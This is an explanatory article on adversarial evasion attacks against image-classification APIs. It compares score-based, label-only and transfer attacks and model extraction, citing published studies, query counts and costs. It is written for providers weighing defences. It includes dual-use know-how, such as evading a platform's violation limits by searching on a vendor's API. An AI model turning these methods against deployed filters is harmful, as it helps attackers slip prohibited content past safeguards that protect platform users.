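# Hiding confidence scores in machine-learning APIs: robustness to transfer attacks and to query attacks

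## How can someone attack a classifier whose inner workings are hidden?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many companies rent out access to their classifiers through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another). The customer sends a picture, the classifier runs on the company's machines, and the customer gets an answer back without ever seeing the program. An attacker can still alter a picture before sending it to try to make the classifier err, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call this attack evasion and the altered picture an adversarial example.

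NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current image classifiers, misclassify it. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture using another model and submit it to the hidden classifier only when it is ready.

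The company can choose to return only the class or to add confidence scores, which help customers identify doubtful cases but also help attackers. Whether withholding the scores protects the company depends on what else the attacker can do and how we measure success.

### From picture to label

CIFAR-10 is a research collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. A cat photograph from it measures 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture consists of 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every input lies between 0 and 1.

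The classifier combines these numbers with its weights, which are numbers learned in training, to produce one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the photograph gets a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Cat gets 0.81, dog 0.11, frog 0.04 and every other class about 0.005. These probabilities are the confidence scores. The predicted label is the class with the largest score, C(x) = argmaxᵢ pᵢ(x), which here is "cat".

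A label-only interface returns only the top class, here "cat", without the scores. Suppose a small change to the picture lowers the cat score to 0.70 and raises the dog score to 0.22. A customer who receives scores sees the shift, but one who receives only labels keeps getting "cat" until the dog score passes the cat score. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible pictures, where the two scores are equal. It separates the pictures classified as cats from those classified as dogs. An evasion attack changes a picture so that it crosses this boundary.

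Trainers and attackers both need a single number, the loss, for how wrong the classifier is on a given picture. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the true class. For the photograph it is 0.21; if an alteration lowered the probability of cat to 0.30, it would be 1.20. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each value in the picture. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The slopes hold only near the picture they were computed for, and the classifier's smoothness is how slowly they change as the picture changes. An attacker with the gradient knows which way to change each value to raise the loss, but computing it requires the classifier's weights, which the provider keeps private.

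### How small is a small change?

Anyone can stop a classifier from answering "cat" by sending a picture of a truck, so the definition of an adversarial example needs a limit. Write x for the original picture, y for its true class and x′ for the altered picture. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

C(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the distance between the two pictures, p specifies which distance measure is used, and ε is the perturbation budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the attacker's task as maximising the loss over all pictures within the budget. This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the classifier must output a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "truck".

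Three distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, ℓ₂ is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ℓ₀ is the number of values that changed. They can rank two alterations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 by both measures, which is smaller than before for ℓ₂ but the maximum possible for ℓ∞.

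A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses for pictures like the cat. It lets the attacker change each of the picture's 3,072 values separately by up to eight steps on the image file's scale, or about three per cent of that scale, in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Each value that is not near an end of the scale has 17 options, so there are up to 17^3,072 candidate pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

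Other researchers set different budgets. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Wang and colleagues allow 16/255, while Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) allow only 4/255 in *RobustBlack*. An attack that does well at 16/255 may do badly at 4/255. A large enough budget makes the test meaningless. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

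Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. Someone who writes malware cares only that the altered program still does its damage, however many bytes have changed. They keep the limits because these are exact, and because a classifier that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. Real attackers may also use cruder methods than those in the definition. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers evaded detection by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

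### What the attacker holds

An attacker's access is usually described as white-box, black-box or, for anything in between, grey-box. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns that papers have used the same word for different assumptions, so it is safer to state exactly what the attacker can access.

An attacker with full access has the model's weights and computes the gradient directly. The weights must first be published, leaked or stolen, but after that the attack takes only computing time.

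In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target's weights alters a picture to fool a surrogate, another model whose weights are available, and then submits the picture to the target. The surrogate must resemble the target, and the attack takes computing time on the attacker's own machine and a single submission. Sometimes a transfer attack is the only option. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on hidden image classifiers, give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's detector before the real attempt.

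How closely a surrogate resembles its target depends a good deal on the data used to train each. Suya and colleagues classify the attacker's data by its overlap with the target's training data (none, partial or complete) and by whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. Research on transfer attacks has concentrated on complete overlap. In practice, an attacker can usually gather plenty of roughly similar pictures from the internet but can seldom draw from the same source as a provider's private collection, so the success rates in these experiments are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve.

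In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered versions of the picture to the target and uses the answers to build the adversarial example. The attacker needs an account with the service. Each query carries a fee, rate limits slow the attack, and the traffic may look suspicious. Suya and colleagues note that these obstacles disappear when the provider ships the classifier in encrypted form to run inside a protected part of the customer's own hardware, because the customer can then query it without limit.

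Query attacks differ in which of the classifier's outputs they use. A score-based attack uses the confidence scores to judge whether an alteration to the input helped, so it needs a provider that returns them. A label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, searches for the decision boundary by observing where the label changes. It needs only the label, which every classification service must return. Score-based attacks usually need fewer queries than label-only attacks, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026).

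Many commercial services return scores for only some classes. According to Suya and colleagues, Google's Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, far too many to return a score for each. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes. Even the winning class's score gives an attacker more information than the label alone. Yet only one of the surveyed attacks was designed for an attacker who sees just the top few scores. Most of the evidence about how much scores help an attacker therefore comes from cases where the attacker sees all the scores or none, and a provider that returns some of them has to interpolate between those cases.

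Attackers can also combine these methods in what Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack, using a surrogate to find a good starting point and then refining it with queries to the target. The provider should not count on keeping its defence secret. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks at most a small, replaceable secret, such as a key.

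### What the success figures measure

If the provider's classifier correctly labels 920 of 1,000 test pictures, its clean accuracy is 92 per cent. Its robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every alteration within the budget. Checking every alteration of the cat picture alone would mean testing so many pictures that their number has thousands of digits. Djilani and colleagues note that, for the usual distances, the exact computation is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks.

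To measure robust accuracy, researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack may miss adversarial examples near some of these pictures, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the bound is loose if the attack is weak.

Robust accuracy also depends on the query budget, the number of queries the attacker may make for one picture. For example, an attack with ε = 8/255 and 500 queries per picture might flip 460 of the 920 correct pictures, leaving a robust accuracy of 46 per cent. With 5,000 queries, the same attack might leave only 200 pictures correct, a robust accuracy of 20 per cent, even though the classifier is unchanged. Published budgets vary more widely than in this invented example. Zimmer and Karame allow 500 queries, while Suya and colleagues allow 100,000 in a targeted test.

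*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against artificial limits on an attacker's computation in security tests, because a classifier is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to make instead of one. A limit on queries is easier to defend, since each query passes through the provider's service, where the provider can charge for it or refuse it. But robustness measured under such a limit depends on the provider's billing and rate limits as well as the classifier, and the result holds only as long as the provider enforces them.

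Attack success rate gives the same information from the attacker's side, but researchers use different denominators. Zimmer and Karame define it as one minus robust accuracy, which is 54 per cent for the 500-query attack. Researchers who attack only the pictures that the classifier originally labelled correctly would report 460 out of 920, or 50 per cent. The two definitions give the same figure when clean accuracy is perfect.

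A provider also has to consider attackers who use more than one method. If a transfer attack flips 300 of the 920 pictures and a query attack flips a different 300, robust accuracy is 62 per cent against either attack alone, but 32 per cent against someone who can use both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each picture separately and counting it as safe only if it withstands every attack in the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly notes that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models, meaning different assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do.

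### The provider's two decisions

The provider chooses whether the API returns only the label, the label with a few top scores, all the scores, or scores it has deliberately altered. It also chooses which attacks to train the classifier against.

The standard defence is adversarial training. During training, the developer repeatedly makes adversarial examples against the current model, labels them correctly, and trains on them, so that the model learns to classify an altered picture of a cat as a cat. The aim is to find weights that keep the loss low on both the original picture and the worst altered version within the budget. NIST counts this among the few defences that have held up, but says it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and needs much more computing. Zimmer and Karame put the computing at up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for one model. Carlini and colleagues warn that a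 model can also overfit to the particular attack used in training, and then look robust in any test that reuses that attack. A provider can instead defend against one route of attack, and Zimmer and Karame observe that researchers have tended to develop defences against transfer attacks and query attacks separately.

Withholding a classifier's confidence scores doesn't change its weights or its decision boundary. Every adversarial example still exists, and one that an attacker prepared on a surrogate model without querying the target works exactly as well as before. Only the search by query gets harder. Researchers use the term gradient masking, usually as a criticism, for defences that make adversarial examples harder to find without moving them farther from the original inputs, and Carlini and colleagues count thresholding a model's outputs as a form of it. But a longer search costs more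 for an attacker who pays for each query, and how much more depends on how much useful information the scores revealed.

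## What do confidence scores give an attacker?

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.8700 for "cat". An attacker raises the red value of one pixel by one step, sends the picture again and gets back 0.8703. Raising the value made the classifier slightly more confident in the right answer, so lowering it should make the classifier less confident. A label-only interface would have returned "cat" both times, so the attacker would not have learned which way to change the pixel.

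Confidence scores let an attacker measure how steeply the score changes as the input changes, without access to the classifier's weights. Each measurement requires a query and covers only one small change to the input, so most research on score-based attacks has tried to achieve the same results with fewer measurements.

### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

The standard way to estimate a slope is to probe on both sides of the current picture:

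∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the number the attacker wants to lower, h is the size of the probe, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so only the i-th value of the picture changes. In the example, h is 1/255. If lowering the red value by one step gives a score of 0.8697, the estimated slope is 0.0006 divided by 2/255, or about 0.077. Lowering the value by the full budget of 8/255 should reduce the cat score by about 0.0024.

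That is a tiny reduction, but the picture has 3,072 values. If the average slope were only a tenth as steep as this one, moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score would cut the predicted score from 0.87 to 0.13. This estimate is rough because the slopes change as the values move, but it shows how changes too small to notice can together change the label.

A one-sided probe would need about half as many queries, because it could reuse one reading of f(x) for every slope. But its error shrinks only in proportion to h. The two-sided error shrinks in proportion to h², because curvature has the same effect on both sides and that effect cancels in the subtraction.

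*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula in an attack. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, or optimising a function using only its values. The untargeted version lowers the difference you get by subtracting the logarithm of the highest other score from the logarithm of the true class's score. The label changes when this difference falls below zero. The attack uses logarithms because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class. Suppose the true class is cat, and its score falls from 0.9990 to 0.9985 while the dog score rises from 0.0010 to 0.0015. The gap between the scores shrinks by only 0.001, but the gap between their logarithms shrinks from 6.91 to 6.50, which is much easier to follow.

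A full two-sided estimate takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for the 32-by-32 cat picture. Chen and colleagues count 536,406 for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception-v3 network. An attack may need hundreds of such estimates. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) lists the prices of five cloud vision services at the time, from $0.17 per thousand queries at Baidu to $1.50 at Google. At those prices, a single estimate for the larger picture would have cost between $91 and $805.

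ZOO estimates the gradient in pieces. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, changes those values and repeats with another batch. For large pictures it searches over a coarser pattern, for example 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to fit. This reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072, but there may be no pattern this coarse that fools the classifier. If progress stalls, the attack switches to a finer pattern and concentrates on the regions where earlier changes were largest. Chen and colleagues report success rates close to those of a leading attack with full access to the weights, and well above those of an attack through a surrogate.

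Their probe size, h = 0.0001, would not work against many real services, because a service that takes ordinary image files cannot register a change smaller than 1/255, which is about 39 times as large. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran into the same limit in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, when they used label-only attacks on a commercial image detector. They think the limit is probably why the detector was harder to fool than their research models.

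### Probing in random directions

An attacker can also change all 3,072 values at once, each by a small random amount, and see what happens to the score. Javeri and colleagues give the usual form of the estimate:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, μ sets the size of the probe, and m is the number of probes. The attacker multiplies each random direction by the change in score it caused and averages the results. If a probe raised a certain red value and the score went up, that is weak evidence that raising the red value raises the score. The probe's other 3,071 changes also affect the score, but because they are random, their effects tend to cancel over many probes.

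Using 50 directions cuts the number of queries from 6,144 to 51, including one for the unchanged picture, but gives a poor estimate of the gradient. For m directions and a picture with d values, the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly √(m/(m + d + 1)), or 0.13 here. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1.

The attacker still does better with rough estimates, because the queries needed for one nearly exact gradient are enough for 120 rough ones, with a step after each. If all the steps have the same length and the slopes change little between them, the 120 rough steps lower the loss about 15 times as far as the one exact step. The rough steps also move the picture in directions that don't lower the loss, which uses up some of the perturbation budget, so the real advantage is smaller. After each step the attacker clips any value that has gone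 outside the budget, then estimates again from the new picture.

The 2018 attack NES (natural evolution strategies) used random-direction estimates of this kind. Its successor, Bandits, needed even fewer queries. It started from the previous estimate, because the gradient changes little from one step to the next, and used one probe for a whole patch of pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

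### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can avoid estimating gradients by using random search, which means making a random change to the input, querying the model once, and keeping the change only if the loss went down. This uses much less of the information in the score than gradient estimation does, because the attacker only needs to know whether the new loss is lower than the old one. But the attacker still needs the score, because with labels alone nearly every comparison would be a tie.

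How well random search works depends on what changes the attacker proposes. SimBA, an early version, makes small changes along fixed orthogonal directions, so a later step cannot undo an earlier mistake. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead makes every proposed change as large as the perturbation budget allows and confines it to a square patch. It is now a standard test of robustness to query attacks.

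The loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts the red, green and blue values by the full budget, choosing up or down at random for each colour. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule and place the square at random in the picture.
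2. For each colour, choose up or down at random, and set every value of that colour in the square to the original value plus or minus ε, clipped to the valid range.
3. Query the classifier with the new picture.
4. Keep the new picture if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack stops when the label changes or the query budget runs out. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. In the setting that Andriushchenko and colleagues use for ImageNet, with a budget of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover five per cent of the picture. That share halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and at four later points. On the 32-by-32 cat picture, the squares would start seven pixels wide and shrink to a single pixel after 2,000 queries.

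Every value stays at one end of its allowed range throughout, unless clipping changes it. This fits an earlier observation that successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end with nearly every value at plus or minus ε, so there is little reason to search in between.

The square shape suits many image classifiers. Their first layer slides small filters over the picture, each covering a window of, say, three by three pixels, and a filter responds most strongly when the change fills its window. A six-by-six square contains 16 complete three-by-three windows, while a three-by-twelve strip, which also has 36 pixels, contains only ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most windows.

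They also tested each design choice on a ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05. When they scattered the changed pixels at random and chose the direction of each change independently, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using a single direction per colour within each square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it to 91. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network for at least half of the pictures on which the attack succeeded.

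Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with other score-based attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. One of the other attacks, SignHunter, estimates only whether each slope is positive or negative.

| Attack (ℓ∞, ε = 0.05) | Failure rate, Inception-v3 | Average queries, Inception-v3 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 | Average queries, ResNet-50 |
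|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |

The average query counts include only the pictures on which each attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on the hard pictures can look more efficient than it is. Under an ℓ₂ budget on Inception-v3, for instance, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5 per cent of the pictures and Square Attack on only 7.1 per cent. On the pictures where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

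These classifiers had no adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained, and Square Attack succeeded on 16 per cent of images with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ten transfer attacks they tried on that model each succeeded on less than 3 per cent, though all of them used surrogates without adversarial training, which work poorly against such a target. Against a much larger and more heavily defended model, Square Attack succeeded on just under 9 per cent.

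Square Attack can also do better than attacks that use the classifier's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an ℓ₂ budget of 2.0 on a handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the true gradient, left a robust accuracy of 59.8 per cent even after 100 restarts. Square Attack left 16.7 per cent in one run of 10,000 queries. The classifier suffers from gradient masking, so its gradients are a poor guide to where the adversarial examples lie. Square Attack avoids this problem because it only compares the loss at points some distance apart. An attacker with the weights could run Square Attack too, so the result shows only that the gradient attack is weak on this classifier.

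Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of random search eventually reaches a point where the loss is almost flat, and their bound on how long this takes grows with the curvature of the loss. The proof leaves out the perturbation budget, and a flat point need not be an adversarial example, so it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. But the bound suggests that even an attacker who never estimates a gradient may find a smooth loss easier to lower.

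### What services return

In the experiments above, the attacker receives a precise score for every class, but many commercial services do not provide this. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that some gave only a single confidence score, such as Alibaba's, which ran from 0 to 100. They argue that a full set of probabilities reveals more, but say their attacks could work with either. That is plausible for the methods described here, since an attacker who cannot see the second-ranked class's score can try to lower the top class's score instead.

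The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked rated images for nudity and adult content in whole numbers from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). A rise in confidence from 0.8700 to 0.8703 would almost never alter the rating. An attacker who saw the rating drop from 5 to 4 would learn that the image was getting closer to passing, which a plain "blocked" would not reveal. But the attacker would have to find that drop with almost no guidance. A five-point scale is therefore much closer to a label than to a probability, and Debenedetti and colleagues treated it as a label, counting 4 and 5 as blocked.

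Researchers disagree about how often attackers will see scores. Javeri and colleagues regard score-based attacks as a serious risk to deployed classifiers that must return confidence scores. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return them. The two views largely concern different products. A company that sells image recognition to developers has a reason to provide scores because its customers want to set their own thresholds. A social network that filters uploads has no such reason, and its users learn only whether a picture was posted.

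Debenedetti and colleagues argue that existing score-based attacks would be easy to notice even if a filter returned scores. These attacks start from the forbidden picture and work towards one that passes, so the filter blocks every query until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues report that Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Square Attack took an average of 73 queries on the undefended ResNet-50. An attack of that length would lead to 72 violations before it succeeded, enough to trigger this first restriction on about ten accounts.

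This protection works only if the attacker has to search for an adversarial image on the platform. The commercial detector's API was designed to receive adult images from customers, and it charged the same for every query whether or not it flagged the image. If a platform buys its filter from a vendor that also sells access to the same model, an attacker could open a customer account with the vendor, search there using whatever scores the vendor provides, and upload only the finished image to the platform. Hiding the scores on the platform would then achieve very little.

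## What can an attacker still do when only the label is returned?

Small alterations to the cat photograph almost never change its label, so label-only attacks start from a picture that the classifier does not label "cat", such as a photograph of a bird. The attacker tries to bring this picture within the perturbation budget by making it more and more like the cat photograph without letting its label become "cat". *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a standardised test of attacks on hidden classifiers, contrasts this with a score-based attack, which starts within the budget and tries to change the label.

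### Finding the boundary and moving along it

The attacker first needs a picture on the decision boundary. Blending the cat and the bird in different proportions gives a line of pictures between them, and somewhere on that line the label stops being "cat". The attacker queries the picture halfway along. If the label is "cat", the boundary lies between that picture and the bird; otherwise it lies between that picture and the cat, so one query halves the part of the line left to search.

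If the two pictures are 10 apart in ℓ₂ distance, the gap is 5 after one query, 2.5 after two, and 10/2¹⁰, or just under 0.01, after ten. Narrowing a gap of D to a tolerance of η takes log₂(D/η) queries, rounded up. With a real service, the last few queries may be wasted, because saving a 32-by-32 picture as an ordinary image file rounds its pixel values, which moves the picture by about 0.06.

The picture found this way is usually still too far from the cat, because the line to one particular bird seldom crosses the boundary at its nearest point. The attacker therefore estimates which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack from 2020, adds small random changes to the boundary picture, queries each result and averages:

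ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, as in the score-based estimate, and m is the number of probes. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the probe's label is not "cat" and −1 if it is. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the pictures classified as cats.

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 3 away from the cat photograph. The attacker's picture is on the boundary but 5 away from the photograph, so it is 4 from that nearest point. The attacker moves the picture 5 away from the boundary in the estimated direction, then bisects back towards the photograph. If the estimate was exact, this path crosses the boundary 3.35 from the photograph, and a second round with the same step reduces the distance to 3.05. With a perturbation budget of 3.1, the attack has succeeded. Real estimates are rough and boundaries curve, so an attack takes many more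 rounds.

### How much one label is worth

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a classifier has two classes and the attacker expects one of them with probability q, the label carries on average

H(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits, which is never more than one. Each bisection query carries exactly one bit if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining gap. A small probe around the original photograph might come back as "cat" 99 times in 100. It then carries only 0.08 bits, and the attacker needs about 12 such queries to gain one bit. With ten classes a label could carry up to 3.3 bits, but an attacker who only wants to know whether the picture still counts as a cat is back to one.

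Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues point out in *Closing the Gap* (2023) that the label shows whether the cat score is larger than the highest other score, but not the size of the difference.

At the boundary, an attacker needs surprisingly few extra queries to make up for the missing scores. If the boundary is flat over the range of the probes, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly √(m/(m + 1.57d)) for m probes and a picture with d values, where 1.57 is π/2. With 50 probes on the cat picture, this gives 0.10, against 0.13 for an estimate from exact scores. About 57 per cent more probes would make up the difference. Most of the extra queries go to reaching the boundary, which the attacker must do before the probes are useful, returning to it by bisection after each step, and working inwards from a picture that starts far outside the budget.

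### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

Boundary Attack (2018), the first attack of this kind, took small random steps near the boundary instead of estimating a direction. It kept the steps that brought the picture closer to the original without restoring the correct label. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it originally needed more than 100,000 queries to make the change reliably small.

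Ilyas and colleagues, who devised NES, tried in the same year to reconstruct the missing score. According to *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on defending against query attacks, they used a discretised score in place of the probability. An attacker can build such a score by sending many noisy copies of a picture and counting how often the wanted label comes back. If 37 of 100 copies are labelled "dog", the score is 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.05. Halving that error takes four times as many queries, and detecting a change of 0.0003, as in the earlier example of a single altered pixel, would take millions.

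OPT minimised the distance to the boundary by trying many random directions and bisecting along each one to measure that distance. Bisection is precise but takes several queries per direction. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump replaced most of these bisections with single yes-or-no queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran all of these attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and counted the queries each needed to bring the median distance down to a set level.

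| Attack | Distance to reach | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ₂ of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 |

The classifier returned the original label for 84 per cent of Boundary Attack's queries, so each yes-or-no answer about whether the label had changed gave the attacker at most 0.63 bits of information on average. For HopSkipJump under the ℓ₂ distance, the share was 54 per cent, which raises that limit to almost one bit.

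RayS got less information from each query than HopSkipJump did, since 74 per cent of its queries returned the original label, but it needed far fewer queries because it searches a much smaller set of changes. Like Square Attack, it moves every value up or down by the same amount and reverses the direction for a whole rectangle at a time. A single query shows whether the reversal brought the boundary closer, and RayS bisects again only if it did.

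Several later attacks use the shape of the boundary. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how qFool and GeoDA treat the boundary as flat because it usually curves little near real pictures. CGBA searches along a semicircle between the original picture and the current boundary picture. In the example above, the semicircle meets the flat boundary at the nearest point, 3 away, so a single search along it would replace the repeated rounds. To place the semicircle, the attacker still has to estimate which way the boundary faces.

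However, a classifier whose boundary is easy to follow isn't necessarily easy to attack. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, networks with smoother boundaries, such as ViT-B/16, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50, whose boundary is more fragmented. One possible reason is that a fragmented boundary is more likely to pass close to any given image.

It is unclear which label-only attack is now the best. CISA, which takes approximate gradients from a surrogate model and corrects them with the target's labels, performed best in Zheng and colleagues' tests. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) ranked CGBA and a variant of it as the best. Later that year, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reported that its own two attacks beat 13 others on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

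*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a defence paper, still says that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. This is compatible with the 328 queries for RayS, which was for an untargeted attack on an undefended classifier. The search takes longer when the attack must produce one particular class, when the perturbation budget is tighter, or when the classifier is adversarially trained.

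### The extra cost of doing without scores

To measure how much harder attacks become when scores are withheld, researchers would need to run the best score-based and label-only attacks on the same classifier with the same budget and distance. Zheng and colleagues come closest. They ran 29 query attacks, targeted and untargeted, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers under ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances. They recorded the success rate and the average and median number of queries, and publish the figures for each model on a leaderboard. But their overview ranks label-only and score-based attacks separately, so it doesn't show how much difference the scores make.

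The rankings show that surrogates help whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. The best score-based attack, MCG, uses a surrogate, as CISA does. Among the attacks that relied on random search, RayS did best with labels and Square Attack did best with scores.

Separate studies of ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison between RayS, which uses only labels, and Square Attack, which uses scores. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 (0.031), while Square Attack needed an average of 73 with a limit of 0.05. At face value, these figures suggest that withholding scores multiplies the number of queries by 4.5. The tighter limit on RayS exaggerates the gap, but comparing a median with an average probably understates it, because a few difficult images pull an average up.

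Even the figure for Square Attack is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries for it on the same architecture with the same budget, which would remove the gap. Javeri and colleagues say that score-based attacks typically use fewer queries and succeed more often, so the gap is probably real. A reasonable guess is that label-only attacks need about five times as many queries for an untargeted ℓ∞ attack on an undefended classifier.

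The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the attack method. HopSkipJump used 11 times as many queries as RayS to reach the same distance on the same classifier. A provider that tested its label-only interface with HopSkipJump alone would greatly overestimate how much protection it gained by hiding the scores.

### Copying the classifier from its answers

An attacker can also build a surrogate by sending the target a collection of pictures, recording the labels it returns and training a model on the pairs. The attacker can then compute gradients on this copy, without further queries, to attack any number of pictures.

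Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how much scores help with copying. The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model that computes its score p from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and a constant β, and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. An attacker who sees p can undo the squeezing:

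ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

This is a linear equation in the d weights w and the constant β. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for every unknown. Across Tramèr and colleagues' data sets, extraction took 41 queries on average, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

Labels don't supply such equations directly. The attacker can bisect to find points on the boundary, where w·x + β is zero, but each point takes many queries, and the total averaged about 2,050. The attacker can use fewer queries by training a rough copy of the model, querying the points the copy is least sure about, and retraining it on the returned labels. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99 per cent of test inputs.

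Tramèr and colleagues also copied softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, and neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units.

| Model copied | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 2,050 (near-exact copy) | 50 |
| Softmax regression | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) | 100 |
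| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (99.16% agreement) | 20 |

The ratio for neural networks understates the advantage of having scores, since the copy made from labels was also less accurate. But even 108,200 queries would have cost only $10.82 at Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per prediction. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an attacker can still copy a model from labels alone, but needs many more queries. They suggest that someone trying to get past an intrusion detector might think the extra queries worthwhile.

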